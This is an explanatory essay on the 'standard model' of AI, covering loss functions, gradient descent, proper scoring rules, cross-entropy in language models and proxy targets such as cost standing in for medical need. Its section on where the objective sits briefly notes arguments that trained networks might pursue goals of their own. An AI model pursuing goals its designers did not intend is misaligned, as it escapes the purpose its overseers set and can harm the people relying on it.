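# The standard model of AI: optimising a fixed objective, and how it applies to supervised deep learning

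## What it means to optimise an objective fixed in advance

In most artificial intelligence research, people write down an objective, usually a formula that gives every possible result a score, and a computer looks for the result that scores best. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the standard model of AI. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) explains that, under this model, a machine is intelligent insofar as one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. People supply those objectives "and the machine does the rest". The objective is fixed because nothing the machine encounters later changes it, and known because the designers give the machine the complete objective at the start.

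Supervised deep learning is one branch of this work. A neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers arranged in layers, learns to make predictions from examples labelled with the right answer. The objective is a measure of prediction error, and training adjusts the network until that error is low. Russell's scheme applies here, but less closely than it does to a chess program, because the training program does the optimising and people then use the network it produces.

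### A pattern common to several fields

AI took its definition of intelligence from a much older theory of rational action. Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld added probability, arguing that people should choose the act with the best average outcome, weighting each possible outcome by its chance. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C, behaves as though maximising the expected value of a score, which economists call utility.

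Russell finds the same structure in many places. A route-finding program receives a cost function and a test for arrival, and returns the lowest-cost sequence of actions that passes the test. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the designer supplies a reward function and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The system then learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total. Control engineers minimise cost functions, and statisticians minimise expected loss, the average penalty for a wrong answer over all the cases that could arise. Supervised learning falls into this last group. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes it as "passively mapping inputs to outputs", in contrast to systems that act and observe the results.

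Few people defend the standard model as a doctrine, but the term describes nearly all AI algorithms fairly well, whatever the researchers who write them believe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* for a newsletter, explains that nobody in the field decided that researchers ought to write down a goal with certainty. Nearly all their algorithms nonetheless assume some specification of the goal, because that is how people do AI research. He makes an exception for human–robot interaction, whose researchers had already struggled with how hard it is to write down objectives.

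Russell thinks the standard model is a mistake. People rarely state what they want completely and correctly, and a more capable machine will pursue a faulty objective more effectively. In his alternative, the assistance game, the machine starts out unsure of the human objective and learns about it from human behaviour. He keeps the standard model as an extreme special case, sound where people can specify the relevant objectives in full "within the machine's scope of action". This condition is important for supervised learning because a program that only labels photographs has a very small scope of action. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats ordinary learning theory, the mathematics of how many examples a system needs to predict well, as a similar special case. It scores a system against many requirements drawn at random, and recovers the ordinary theory by putting all the probability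 on a single requirement.

### Loss, feedback and a warning

Scoring an answer by how far it misses is older than computing. Around 1800 Adrien-Marie Legendre proposed fitting equations to observations by choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared errors. In 1939 the mathematician Abraham Wald remarked that in industrial production one can often "express the importance of an error in terms of money" (quoted in Campolo, 2025, *Loss*). Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds the main concepts of statistical decision theory already present in Wald's 1939 paper, including loss and risk, though not always under those names. Wald wrote "weight function", and still used that term in a 1950 book. According to the University of St Andrews' *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (L)*, Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick introduced "loss function" in 1949.

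In Wald's factory, the loss is money that somebody loses and could look up in the accounts. The quantities that later loss functions measure are still called losses, but often they aren't amounts of money.

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, credits it with getting Wiener interested in purpose. It led to a short essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which explains purposeful behaviour by negative feedback. The error, or gap between an object's present state and its goal, steers what the object does next. The essay's example is a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. It contrasts the torpedo with a clock, which is built for a purpose but whose movement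 does not tend toward any final condition.

Frank Rosenblatt applied feedback to learning machines with the perceptron, a simple neural network he introduced in 1958. Campolo points out how much this shifted the meaning of error. For an astronomer, error had been the distance between a measurement and an unknown true value, whereas for Rosenblatt it was the difference between the machine's response and a desired response that somebody has to supply. LeCun (2016) gives the perceptron's learning rule in a lecture. If the desired output is +1 and the machine gives −1, the rule increases the weights on the positive inputs and decreases the weights on the negative ones. It does the reverse in the opposite case and changes nothing if the two outputs agree.

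*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) suggests that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight from war games could win on points while sacrificing national survival, if the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. Wiener therefore advised making certain, before starting, that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one people actually want. He was writing about machines that act too fast or too irrevocably for people to interrupt, and much of the article concerns speed. A wrong objective does far less harm where people have time to look at the result and start again.

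### Optimisation as a search

An optimisation problem consists of a set of candidates and a function that scores them, and solving it requires a search procedure. Wiener's article describes a game-playing program that gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained or lost and the mobility of the pieces, adds them up for every legal play, and makes the play with the highest total. The weights never change, so an opponent finds the program rigid. A learning version stops from time to time to review the record of past games and look for the weighting that best matches the games that were won. The candidates are now weightings instead of plays, and the score is agreement with the record. After ten to twenty hours of play, checkers programs that learned this way could beat the people who had programmed them.

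Training a neural network resembles the learning version. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) defines the general problem in every kind of machine learning as minimising an objective function over a class of functions. For a neural network, the class contains every function the network could compute under some setting of its weights. The search scores candidates only by the objective function. If two networks get the same score, the details of the search procedure determine which one it returns, whatever people might have preferred.

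The objective is fixed in the sense that the machine does not change it during a training run. Engineers often change it between runs. When they dislike what training produced, they alter the formula and train again. People therefore already do much of the correction that Russell wants to build into machines, but they can correct only the faults they notice.

### How supervised learning works

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain the method with a program that sorts pictures into houses, cars, people and pets. The engineer collects a large set of pictures and labels each one with its category. The picture is the input, and the label is the target the system has to predict. The network gives each picture four scores, one per category. The scores depend on the network's parameters, or weights, which LeCun and colleagues liken to knobs. Large networks had hundreds of millions of them in the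 2010s. Before training, the right category is unlikely to get the highest score.

A loss function compares the output with the target and returns a penalty, small for a good prediction and large for a bad one. Averaging the penalty over the $n$ labelled examples gives the training loss:

$$L(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x_i$ the $i$-th input, $y_i$ its target and $\ell$ the loss function. The choice of $\ell$ depends on the kind of task. Vladimir Vapnik, whose theory of statistical learning Campolo discusses, used the squared error for predicting quantities and a count of errors for recognising categories.

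Training lowers $L$ by gradient descent. For each weight $w_j$, calculus gives the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The algorithm then moves every weight a small step against its slope:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The smallest possible network has one weight, $w$, and predicts $w$ times its input. If its only training example has input 2 and target 6, and $w$ starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is $2\times(2-6)\times 2=-16$, so with $\eta=0.05$ the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The prediction is now 3.6 and the squared error 5.76. Further steps bring $w$ closer to 3, where the error is zero. Training a real network adjusts all its weights together in the same way. Backpropagation, which made this practical in the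 1980s, computes the slopes by starting at the output layer and moving backwards.

LeCun compares training to walking down a mountain in fog towards a village in the valley, always taking the steepest way down. Each step uses only a sample of the data, so its direction is slightly wrong and the path wanders. The walker is not guaranteed to reach the lowest point. The researchers who popularised backpropagation in 1986 could not prove that it would avoid getting stuck, but argued from simulations that it worked well enough across a wide range of tasks.

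A large enough network can reach a low training loss simply by fitting the examples it has seen, including mislabelled ones. So engineers hold some labelled examples back. They usually split the data into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for choices such as when to stop, and a test set for a final measurement. In a Manning textbook's worked examples on film reviews, topics and house prices, performance on new data began to diverge from performance on the training data after only a few passes through the examples, while the training figures kept improving. Engineers call this overfitting. The main result they report is usually measured on the held-out examples. For instance, a well-known 2012 network, trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, was right on its first guess for 62.5% of its test images.

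Optimisation is a somewhat odd name for this, because in pure optimisation lowering the function is the goal in itself. *How Learning Differs from Pure Optimization*, part of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, notes that in most machine learning people care about performance on the test set and reduce a different function in the hope that this will help. *Model-Based Deep Learning* (2022) likewise treats the training loss as a surrogate, partly because engineers add terms and mechanisms that behave differently, or do nothing, after training.

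Maier and colleagues break the resulting shortfall into parts. Write $R$ for the expected loss over the cases that the system will really meet. Let $\hat f$ be the network that training delivers, $\tilde f$ the one with the lowest training loss that the architecture allows, $f_\Theta$ the one with the lowest expected loss that the architecture allows, and $f^*$ the best function of any kind. Then

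$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(\tilde f)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{R(\tilde f)-R(f_\Theta)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(f_\Theta)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}$$

The optimisation term comes from a search that stops short, the estimation term from learning on a finite sample, and the approximation term from the limits of the architecture. The optimisation term can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three can. A network that stops training early can do better on new cases than the one that fits the training data best, which is why engineers stop early. In practice the total is still above zero, so the trained network is not the minimiser of expected loss that the formula specifies.

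### Where the objective sits

People use the word "objective" for three things that exist in different places, and arguments about AI go wrong when they confuse them. The purpose is what the people who build or use a system want from it, such as finding the pictures of the dog among forty thousand holiday pictures. It exists in their minds and perhaps in a contract. The training objective is the function that the training algorithm minimises, such as the average penalty on labelled pictures, and it is part of the training program. A learned goal would be an outcome that the trained network itself pursues. If it existed, it would be in the weights, but many networks may have no such goal.

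Training the picture sorter involves feedback from error in the sense of the 1943 essay, since the gap between output and target drives the next change to the weights. This feedback stops when training ends. The finished sorter still turns pixels into scores, but it has no targets to compare them with and does nothing to reduce its error. By the essay's definitions, the training run behaves like the torpedo, while the finished sorter is much more like the clock, an orderly and useful device made for somebody else's purpose.

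In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Russell said that two of the most popular kinds of reinforcement learning agent "don't even have a representation of the objective at all". The reward signal comes from the training framework, and the agent has no way to consider whether its objective is wrong. This is even more true of a supervised network, because the loss function is part of the training program, and people can delete it after training without changing the network's predictions. Russell's remark goes a bit far for reinforcement learning, because many such agents, by his own account in *If We Succeed*, store estimates of how valuable various situations are. These estimates are at least a trace of the reward, even if the rule that assigns it is missing.

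Russell also called the agent "just an optimizer of that objective", a claim that needs separate support. An algorithm selected the network for its low loss, but it does not follow that the network works to keep loss low, or works towards anything. Many people believe that training yields a model that satisfies its stated objective, which Maier and colleagues call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. They find the way of speaking behind this belief in the leading textbook on reinforcement learning, which describes agents as having the goal of maximising reward. Their decomposition shows that the assumption fails even as a claim about scores. Supporting it as a claim about what a network pursues would take different evidence, from the network's behaviour in new situations or from its internal workings. Some researchers do argue that training can produce networks that search for ways to reach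 goals of their own.

People turn a purpose into a working network by making decisions in a fairly regular order. They express the purpose as an error that a computer can calculate, choose the quantity the network will predict, which may only stand in for the one that matters, and decide how heavily to penalise each kind of mistake. They then train the network and measure its error on held-out examples. This test leaves other questions open, including what the network pursues, if it pursues anything. Language models go through the same stages, with text as the target. Once a system is in use, its predictions can change the outcomes it was built to predict.

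## Writing the purpose as an error to be minimised

Suppose a hospital wants a program that can tell from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. Before a computer can work on this, somebody has to write "being wrong about pneumonia" as a formula. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas, da Silva and colleagues call this the first step of the standard approach to designing machine learning algorithms. They add that any candidate network's true score on this formula is unknown. The formula covers all the cases that could arise, so the algorithm has to estimate the score from a sample.

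### Expected loss and training loss

Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for X-ray $x$, and let the target $y$ be 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. If patients arrive at random, the pairs $(x,y)$ follow some probability distribution $P$, and for a loss function $\ell$ the expected loss is

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

This is the average penalty over all possible patients, weighted by how common each kind is. Chawla, Nakov and colleagues (2022), in *Ten Years after ImageNet*, call it the ideal objective but "not actionable", because nobody knows $P$. A hospital that knew $P$ could calculate the probability of pneumonia for any X-ray and would not need a network.

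The hospital has only the records of past patients, so it instead minimises the training loss $L(f)$, the average penalty over those records. This substitution is usually called empirical risk minimisation, as in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists by Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025). The law of large numbers justifies it, because for any network chosen in advance, the average penalty over many independent patients drawn from $P$ will be close to the expected loss. This requires past patients to resemble future ones and the network to be chosen without looking at the records. Training breaks the second condition because it picks the network that does best on those records, so the chosen network's training loss tends to be lower than its expected loss.

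### Ten patients with the same X-ray

Ten patients, seven of whom have pneumonia, have X-rays that are identical as inputs to the network. The network must therefore output the same predicted probability of pneumonia, $q$, for all ten. We assume for now that seven in ten is also the true rate for X-rays like these.

Under squared error, each patient with pneumonia costs $(1-q)^2$ and each of the others costs $q^2$. The average is

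$$0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2$$

Its slope is $2(q-0.7)$, which is negative below 0.7 and positive above it, so the lowest point is at $q=0.7$.

Log loss charges minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. That is $-\ln q$ for a patient with pneumonia and $-\ln(1-q)$ for one without, and the average is

$$-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The slope, $-0.7/q+0.3/(1-q)$, is zero when $0.7(1-q)=0.3q$, which again gives $q=0.7$. The expected log loss at $q=0.7$ is $0.7\times 0.3567+0.3\times 1.2040=0.611$. At $q=0.9$ it is $0.7\times 0.1054+0.3\times 2.3026=0.765$. Predicting 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the loss on the seven patients who are ill, but it raises the loss on the three who are not by enough to increase the average.

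If we count mistakes instead, 0.51 is as good a prediction as 0.99. The usual decision rule turns any $q$ above 0.5 into "yes", which is wrong for three patients in ten. It turns any $q$ below 0.5 into "no", which is wrong for seven, so "yes" is the better answer.

| Prediction $q$ | Log loss | Squared error | Share of mistakes | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.950 | 0.37 | 0.7 | 0.58 |
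| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | **0.611** | **0.21** | **0.3** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | **0.3** | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | **0.3** | **0.30** |

(The 0.3 at $q=0.6$ also ties for lowest.) The last column measures error by the plain distance between prediction and outcome. Its average, $0.7-0.4q$, keeps falling all the way to $q=1$, so a network trained on it would report certainty about a group in which three patients in ten are healthy, even though plain distance seems at least as natural a measure as its square. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) criticise the linear score for the same reason. It rewards a forecaster according to the probability she gave to the actual outcome, which is intuitively appealing but encourages her to exaggerate the probability of whatever she thinks most likely.

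A hospital with only these ten records could not know that the true rate is 0.7. Even at that rate, a random group of ten will contain exactly seven cases only about 27% of the time. If the group contained eight, the training loss would be lowest at $q=0.8$, where it would be 0.500. The expected loss of that prediction is 0.639, worse than the 0.611 at 0.7, even though 0.8 would fit the hospital's ten records better.

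### The general result for proper losses

A loss is proper if nobody can lower their expected penalty by reporting something other than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report makes the expected penalty higher. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea back at least to Good in 1952 and the term, apparently, to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Much of the work came from weather forecasting, where people wanted to score forecasters in a way that encouraged them to state what they really believed. Statisticians usually say "scoring rule" instead of "loss" and often count a high score as good, in which case reversing the sign gives a loss function.

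For log loss and squared error the proof takes a line each. Let $p$ be the true probability and $q$ the reported one. Subtracting the expected loss of reporting $p$ from the expected loss of reporting $q$ leaves

$$\text{squared error: }(q-p)^2\qquad\quad \text{log loss: }p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Neither expression can be negative, and each is zero only when $q=p$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the X-ray example it is 0.154, the difference between 0.765 and 0.611. The remaining 0.611 is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and no predictor given only these X-rays can get below it.

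There is also a recipe for every such loss. Take any smooth function $H$ on the interval from 0 to 1 that curves downwards, like an arch, and define the two penalties as

$$\ell(q,1)=H(q)+(1-q)H'(q),\qquad \ell(q,0)=H(q)-qH'(q)$$

Weighting the first by $p$ and the second by $1-p$, and collecting terms, gives the expected loss:

$$p\,\ell(q,1)+(1-p)\,\ell(q,0)=H(q)+(p-q)H'(q)$$

The right-hand side is the height, at $p$, of the straight line that touches the arch at $q$. A line that touches an arch never goes below it, so the expected loss is at least $H(p)$, and it equals $H(p)$ when $q=p$. If the arch has no straight stretches, the two are equal only then. Choosing $H(q)=q(1-q)$ gives squared error, and the entropy gives log loss. Gneiting and Raftery also prove the converse, that every proper loss has this form under some technical conditions, in a theorem they credit to McCarthy and Savage.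 Counting mistakes corresponds to an arch made of two straight lines that meet at one half, so it is proper but not strictly proper.

So far there has been only one X-ray. The expected loss over all patients is an average of such calculations, one for each possible input. If the network can give every input its own output, it minimises the whole by minimising each part, and the best output for input $x$ is

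$$f^*(x)=P(y=1\mid x)$$

the probability of pneumonia among patients whose X-rays look like $x$. When the target is a quantity, such as a length of stay in hospital, Duarte and colleagues show that squared error leads to the average of the target among cases with input $x$. This holds whether or not the errors follow a bell curve, as textbooks often assume.

### Why training uses cross-entropy

A hospital is likely to judge its program by how often it is right, but the program has to be trained on a different measure because gradient descent needs a slope. Suppose the network's prediction for the ten patients moves from 0.60 to 0.61. The number of mistakes stays at three, so its slope is zero and gives no indication of which way to change the weights. The count changes only when a prediction crosses 0.5, where it jumps and has no slope.

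Log loss changes smoothly. Machine learning researchers usually call it cross-entropy, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of how to assess predicted probabilities, explains. The last layer of a network with a yes-or-no target normally produces an unrestricted score $z$, which the logistic function converts into a probability, $q=1/(1+e^{-z})$. For one patient, the slope of the log loss with respect to $z$ is then simply

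$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}=q-y$$

Averaged over the ten patients, the slope is $q-0.7$. The score starts at $z=0$, where $q=0.5$ and the slope is $-0.2$. Because the slope is negative, the score rises, in smaller and smaller steps, until $z$ is about 0.85 and $q$ is 0.7.

Squared error also has a slope and is strictly proper, but it combines badly with the logistic function. If the network gives a patient with pneumonia a probability of 0.01, the slope under log loss is $-0.99$, close to the steepest possible. Under squared error it is about $-0.02$, so training barely corrects one of the network's worst mistakes. However, a few such cases can dominate the average under log loss. If the network gave even one patient's true condition a probability of zero, the loss would be infinite.

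Log loss also depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Bernardo showed in 1979 that, under some regularity conditions, the logarithm is essentially the only proper rule with this property when there are more than two possible outcomes. He thought forecasts should be judged this way. Atmospheric scientists disagreed, and Gneiting and Raftery side partly with them, because a forecaster who expected 19 degrees on a day that reached 20 did better than one who expected 5.

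### When the replacement leads to the same decisions

Cross-entropy is a surrogate, a loss that stands in for the one people care about. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) asked when minimising a surrogate also minimises the number of mistakes. A further reason they had for using a surrogate is that finding the function with the fewest mistakes on a sample is computationally intractable for many families of functions, even with methods that don't need slopes.

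They write the two answers as $+1$ and $-1$ and multiply the network's score by the correct answer. The result, the margin $\alpha$, is positive if the decision is correct. A surrogate is a function $\varphi(\alpha)$ that penalises low margins, and for cross-entropy it is $\varphi(\alpha)=\ln(1+e^{-\alpha})$. They call a surrogate classification-calibrated if, whenever one answer is more probable than the other, forcing the score to have the wrong sign always raises the lowest achievable expected loss. If $\varphi$ is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, it is classification-calibrated exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at zero. Cross-entropy meets this condition, with a slope of $-\tfrac12$.

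They also give an example of a penalty that fails. It equals $e^{-2\alpha}$ for negative margins and $e^{-\alpha}$ for positive ones, so it is convex and always falls as the margin grows, as a penalty should, but it has a kink at zero. If 40% of a group of patients have pneumonia, its expected value is lowest at a score of zero, which corresponds to neither answer, although "no" would be right more often.

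For calibrated losses the paper proves an inequality. Let $R_{01}$ be the expected share of mistakes and $R_\varphi$ the expected surrogate loss, and let a star mark the lowest value that any function could reach. Then

$$\psi\big(R_{01}(f)-R_{01}^*\big)\le R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*$$

where $\psi$ is an increasing function that depends on the surrogate. As the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, the share of mistakes has to approach its own. For cross-entropy, $\psi(\theta)$ is at least $\theta^2/2$, so the excess share of mistakes is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. A network whose expected cross-entropy is within 0.005 of the best possible therefore makes at most ten percentage points more mistakes than the best possible decision rule, which is a fairly weak assurance for such a small gap.

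Further from the minimum, cross-entropy and accuracy can rank two networks in opposite orders. For the same ten patients, a prediction of 0.9 has an expected log loss of 0.765 and leads to "yes", which is wrong three times in ten. A prediction of 0.49 has a lower log loss, 0.701, but leads to "no", which is wrong seven times in ten. Engineers who compare the networks only by cross-entropy would choose the one that predicts 0.49.

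The theorem also assumes that the search covers every possible function, but an actual network can compute only some of them. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves guarantees for narrower families of functions, including networks with one hidden layer. It finds that no useful guarantee of this kind exists for the losses commonly used to train systems against adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) reports that no convex loss can be consistent in that setting.

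Convexity helps deep learning less than it helped the methods Bartlett and colleagues had in mind. In 2006 they wrote that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks. When the score is a linear function of the parameters, a convex loss gives a bowl-shaped problem that a computer can solve efficiently. Cross-entropy is convex in a neural network's score but generally not in its weights, so the promise of an efficient search no longer holds. The calibration result still applies because it concerns only scores.

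### Cross-entropy as maximum likelihood

Statisticians reach the same formula from a different starting point. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters under which the observed data would have been most probable. If the network predicts $q$ for each of the ten patients, the probability of their ten recorded outcomes, taken as independent, is

$$q^7(1-q)^3$$

This probability is 0.00222 at $q=0.7$ and 0.00048 at $q=0.9$, so the data are about 4.6 times more probable under $q=0.7$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by ten and changing the sign gives $-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$, the log loss from before. None of these steps changes the best value of $q$, so minimising cross-entropy on the training examples is the same as maximising their likelihood.

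Maximum likelihood also leads to squared error if the targets are assumed to follow a bell curve of constant width around the prediction. Gneiting and Raftery treat maximum likelihood as one of a larger family of methods, each of which optimises the average of a strictly proper score over the data. With unlimited data, every method in the family leads to the true parameters, provided the model contains them. The choice of score matters when the model is too limited to contain them, because different losses penalise errors differently.

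### Predicting the next word

The same objective trains language models. Their targets are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every position in a text provides an example. For the input "The X-ray shows signs of", the target might be "pneumonia". Nobody has to label the examples, because each target is the next token in the text.

The network gives a score to every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. This makes next-word prediction a classification task with a very large number of categories. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write the loss for documents of $n$ tokens as

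$$L(q)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q\big(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a document from the training distribution, and $q(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gives to the actual token at position $i$, given the tokens before it. This is log loss again. If seven in ten texts that begin in a certain way continue with "pneumonia", the best probability to give that word is 0.7.

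The model's probability for a whole document is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. As Cao and Vempala point out, a model that minimises next-token loss therefore also maximises the likelihood of entire documents. Any reduction in the loss, multiplied by $n$, equals the reduction in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real documents and the model's. Although the objective scores one token at a time, a model that reached its minimum would completely describe how the training texts are distributed. Reaching that minimum may take impossible amounts of computation. For example, a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" has a definite continuation, and to predict such continuations for large enough numbers, a model would have to be able to factor them.

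Cross-entropy does not account for how similar two tokens are, as *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) notes. If the word in the text is "pneumonia", the penalty is the same whether the model put the rest of its probability on "bronchitis" or on "furniture". The meteorologists' objection to the logarithm also applies here.

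A language model also needs a decision rule to turn its token probabilities into text. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, assume that the next-token probabilities are correct after training and ask how to choose the tokens. Drawing each token at random according to its probability produces text with the same distribution as the original text, but it is a poor method if the user wants the single most probable answer. Always taking the most probable next token can also miss that answer. Suppose a reply starts with "yes" with probability 0.6, followed by one of three equally likely endings, and with "no" with probability 0.4, followed by one certain ending. Choosing the most probable token at each step gives a reply that begins with "yes" and has probability 0.2, while the reply that begins with "no" has probability 0.4.

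Trauger and Tewari simulated small artificial languages and found that choosing the output word by word still missed the best output about 10% of the time when the sequences were short and the probabilities sharply peaked. They also prove that no efficient method finds the best output for every distribution. The right method depends on whether the user wants an accurate answer or a fresh piece of writing, but the training loss is the same in both cases.

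### What the ideal minimum contains

Minimising cross-entropy would give the true probability of each target for each input if the data were unlimited, the network could compute any function, and the search always found the minimum. Real training only approximates this. The ideal case is still useful to consider, because poor training can't explain any shortcomings that remain in it.

These probabilities are correct for the distribution the training examples came from, which may differ from the one in which people use the system. Duarte and colleagues warn about the common practice in particle physics of training on equal numbers of signal and background events when real signals are rare. Suppose a hospital similarly trains a network on equal numbers of patients with and without pneumonia, and the network is then used at a clinic where only 10% of patients have the disease. If it reports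 0.7 for an X-ray at the clinic, and the disease looks the same on X-rays in both places, the correct probability is about 0.21 by Bayes' theorem. A doctor who took the 0.7 at face value would be badly misled, even though the network had minimised its objective perfectly.

The inputs also limit what minimising the error can achieve. Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 university students from their scores in nine entrance exams. They used three standard methods, one of them a neural network, and all three predicted grades that were on average too high for men and too low for women. Better training would not necessarily have removed this gap. If women go on to earn higher grades than men with the same exam scores, the average grade for any set of scores lies between the two groups' averages, and predicting that overall average minimises squared error. Thomas and colleagues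 reduced the gap by adding a limit on the difference between the two groups' average errors, which the original objective did not include.

A hospital might use the figure of 0.7 to decide who gets antibiotics, who sees a doctor first or how many beds to prepare. These uses call for different decision rules and different views of which mistakes are worse. The cross-entropy formula includes an input, a target and a predicted probability, but not the purpose of the prediction.

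## Choosing what to predict

A hospital records pneumonia through entries that people make, such as a radiologist's reading of an X-ray or a code on an insurance claim. Engineers who train a network on those records choose one kind of entry as the target. The entry is usually a proxy, which means it stands in for something the hospital cares about more, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. At best, a network trained to minimise the objective predicts the true probability of the entry.

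### What a perfect predictor inherits

Let $h$ be the quantity people care about and $y$ the recorded target, in the same units. Under squared error, the ideal network outputs the average target among cases with input $x$, and this average has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]=\mathbb{E}[h\mid x]+\mathbb{E}[y-h\mid x]$$

The second part is the average gap between the record and the quantity of interest, for cases that look like $x$. If the gap is the same for every input, all the outputs are off by the same amount and the network still ranks the cases correctly. Random errors also often do little harm to the ranking. If a clerk enters the wrong diagnosis for one patient in ten, regardless of who the patient is, a true rate of 0.7 is recorded as 0.66 and one of 0.3 as 0.34.

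Ranking patients by predicted cost can go wrong when the inputs predict the gap between cost and illness. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic illness on patients in one town and $1,600 in another, where the nearest clinic is far away. A patient with four illnesses in the first town costs $8,000, and so does a patient with five in the second. A perfect predictor of cost gives them the same score, although the second patient is sicker. A crude network might miss the difference between the towns, but a better one will learn it because that lowers the prediction error.

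### Cost as a measure of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had unusual access to its inputs, scores and training objective, and could link them to patients' health records.

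Ideally the software would identify the patients whom the programme would help most, which is a question about cause and effect. Health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. The developers used cost to represent need. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

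The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

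To estimate how the gap affected selection, the researchers simulated a list without it. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted cost almost equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Transport, work and childcare can make it harder for poorer patients to get to a doctor, doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust the health system less. Whatever the causes, an algorithm that predicted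 spending accurately would understate how ill Black patients were.

The researchers then trained three new predictors in the same way but on different targets, and tested them on patients held back from training. The table describes the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
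|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group, while the figures in the other columns changed by less than five percentage points. All three models would have seemed reasonable to anyone comparing their overall predictive performance. The 26.7% is a better guide than the 46.5% to what a new target can achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no predictor has in advance.

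Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, whereas picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

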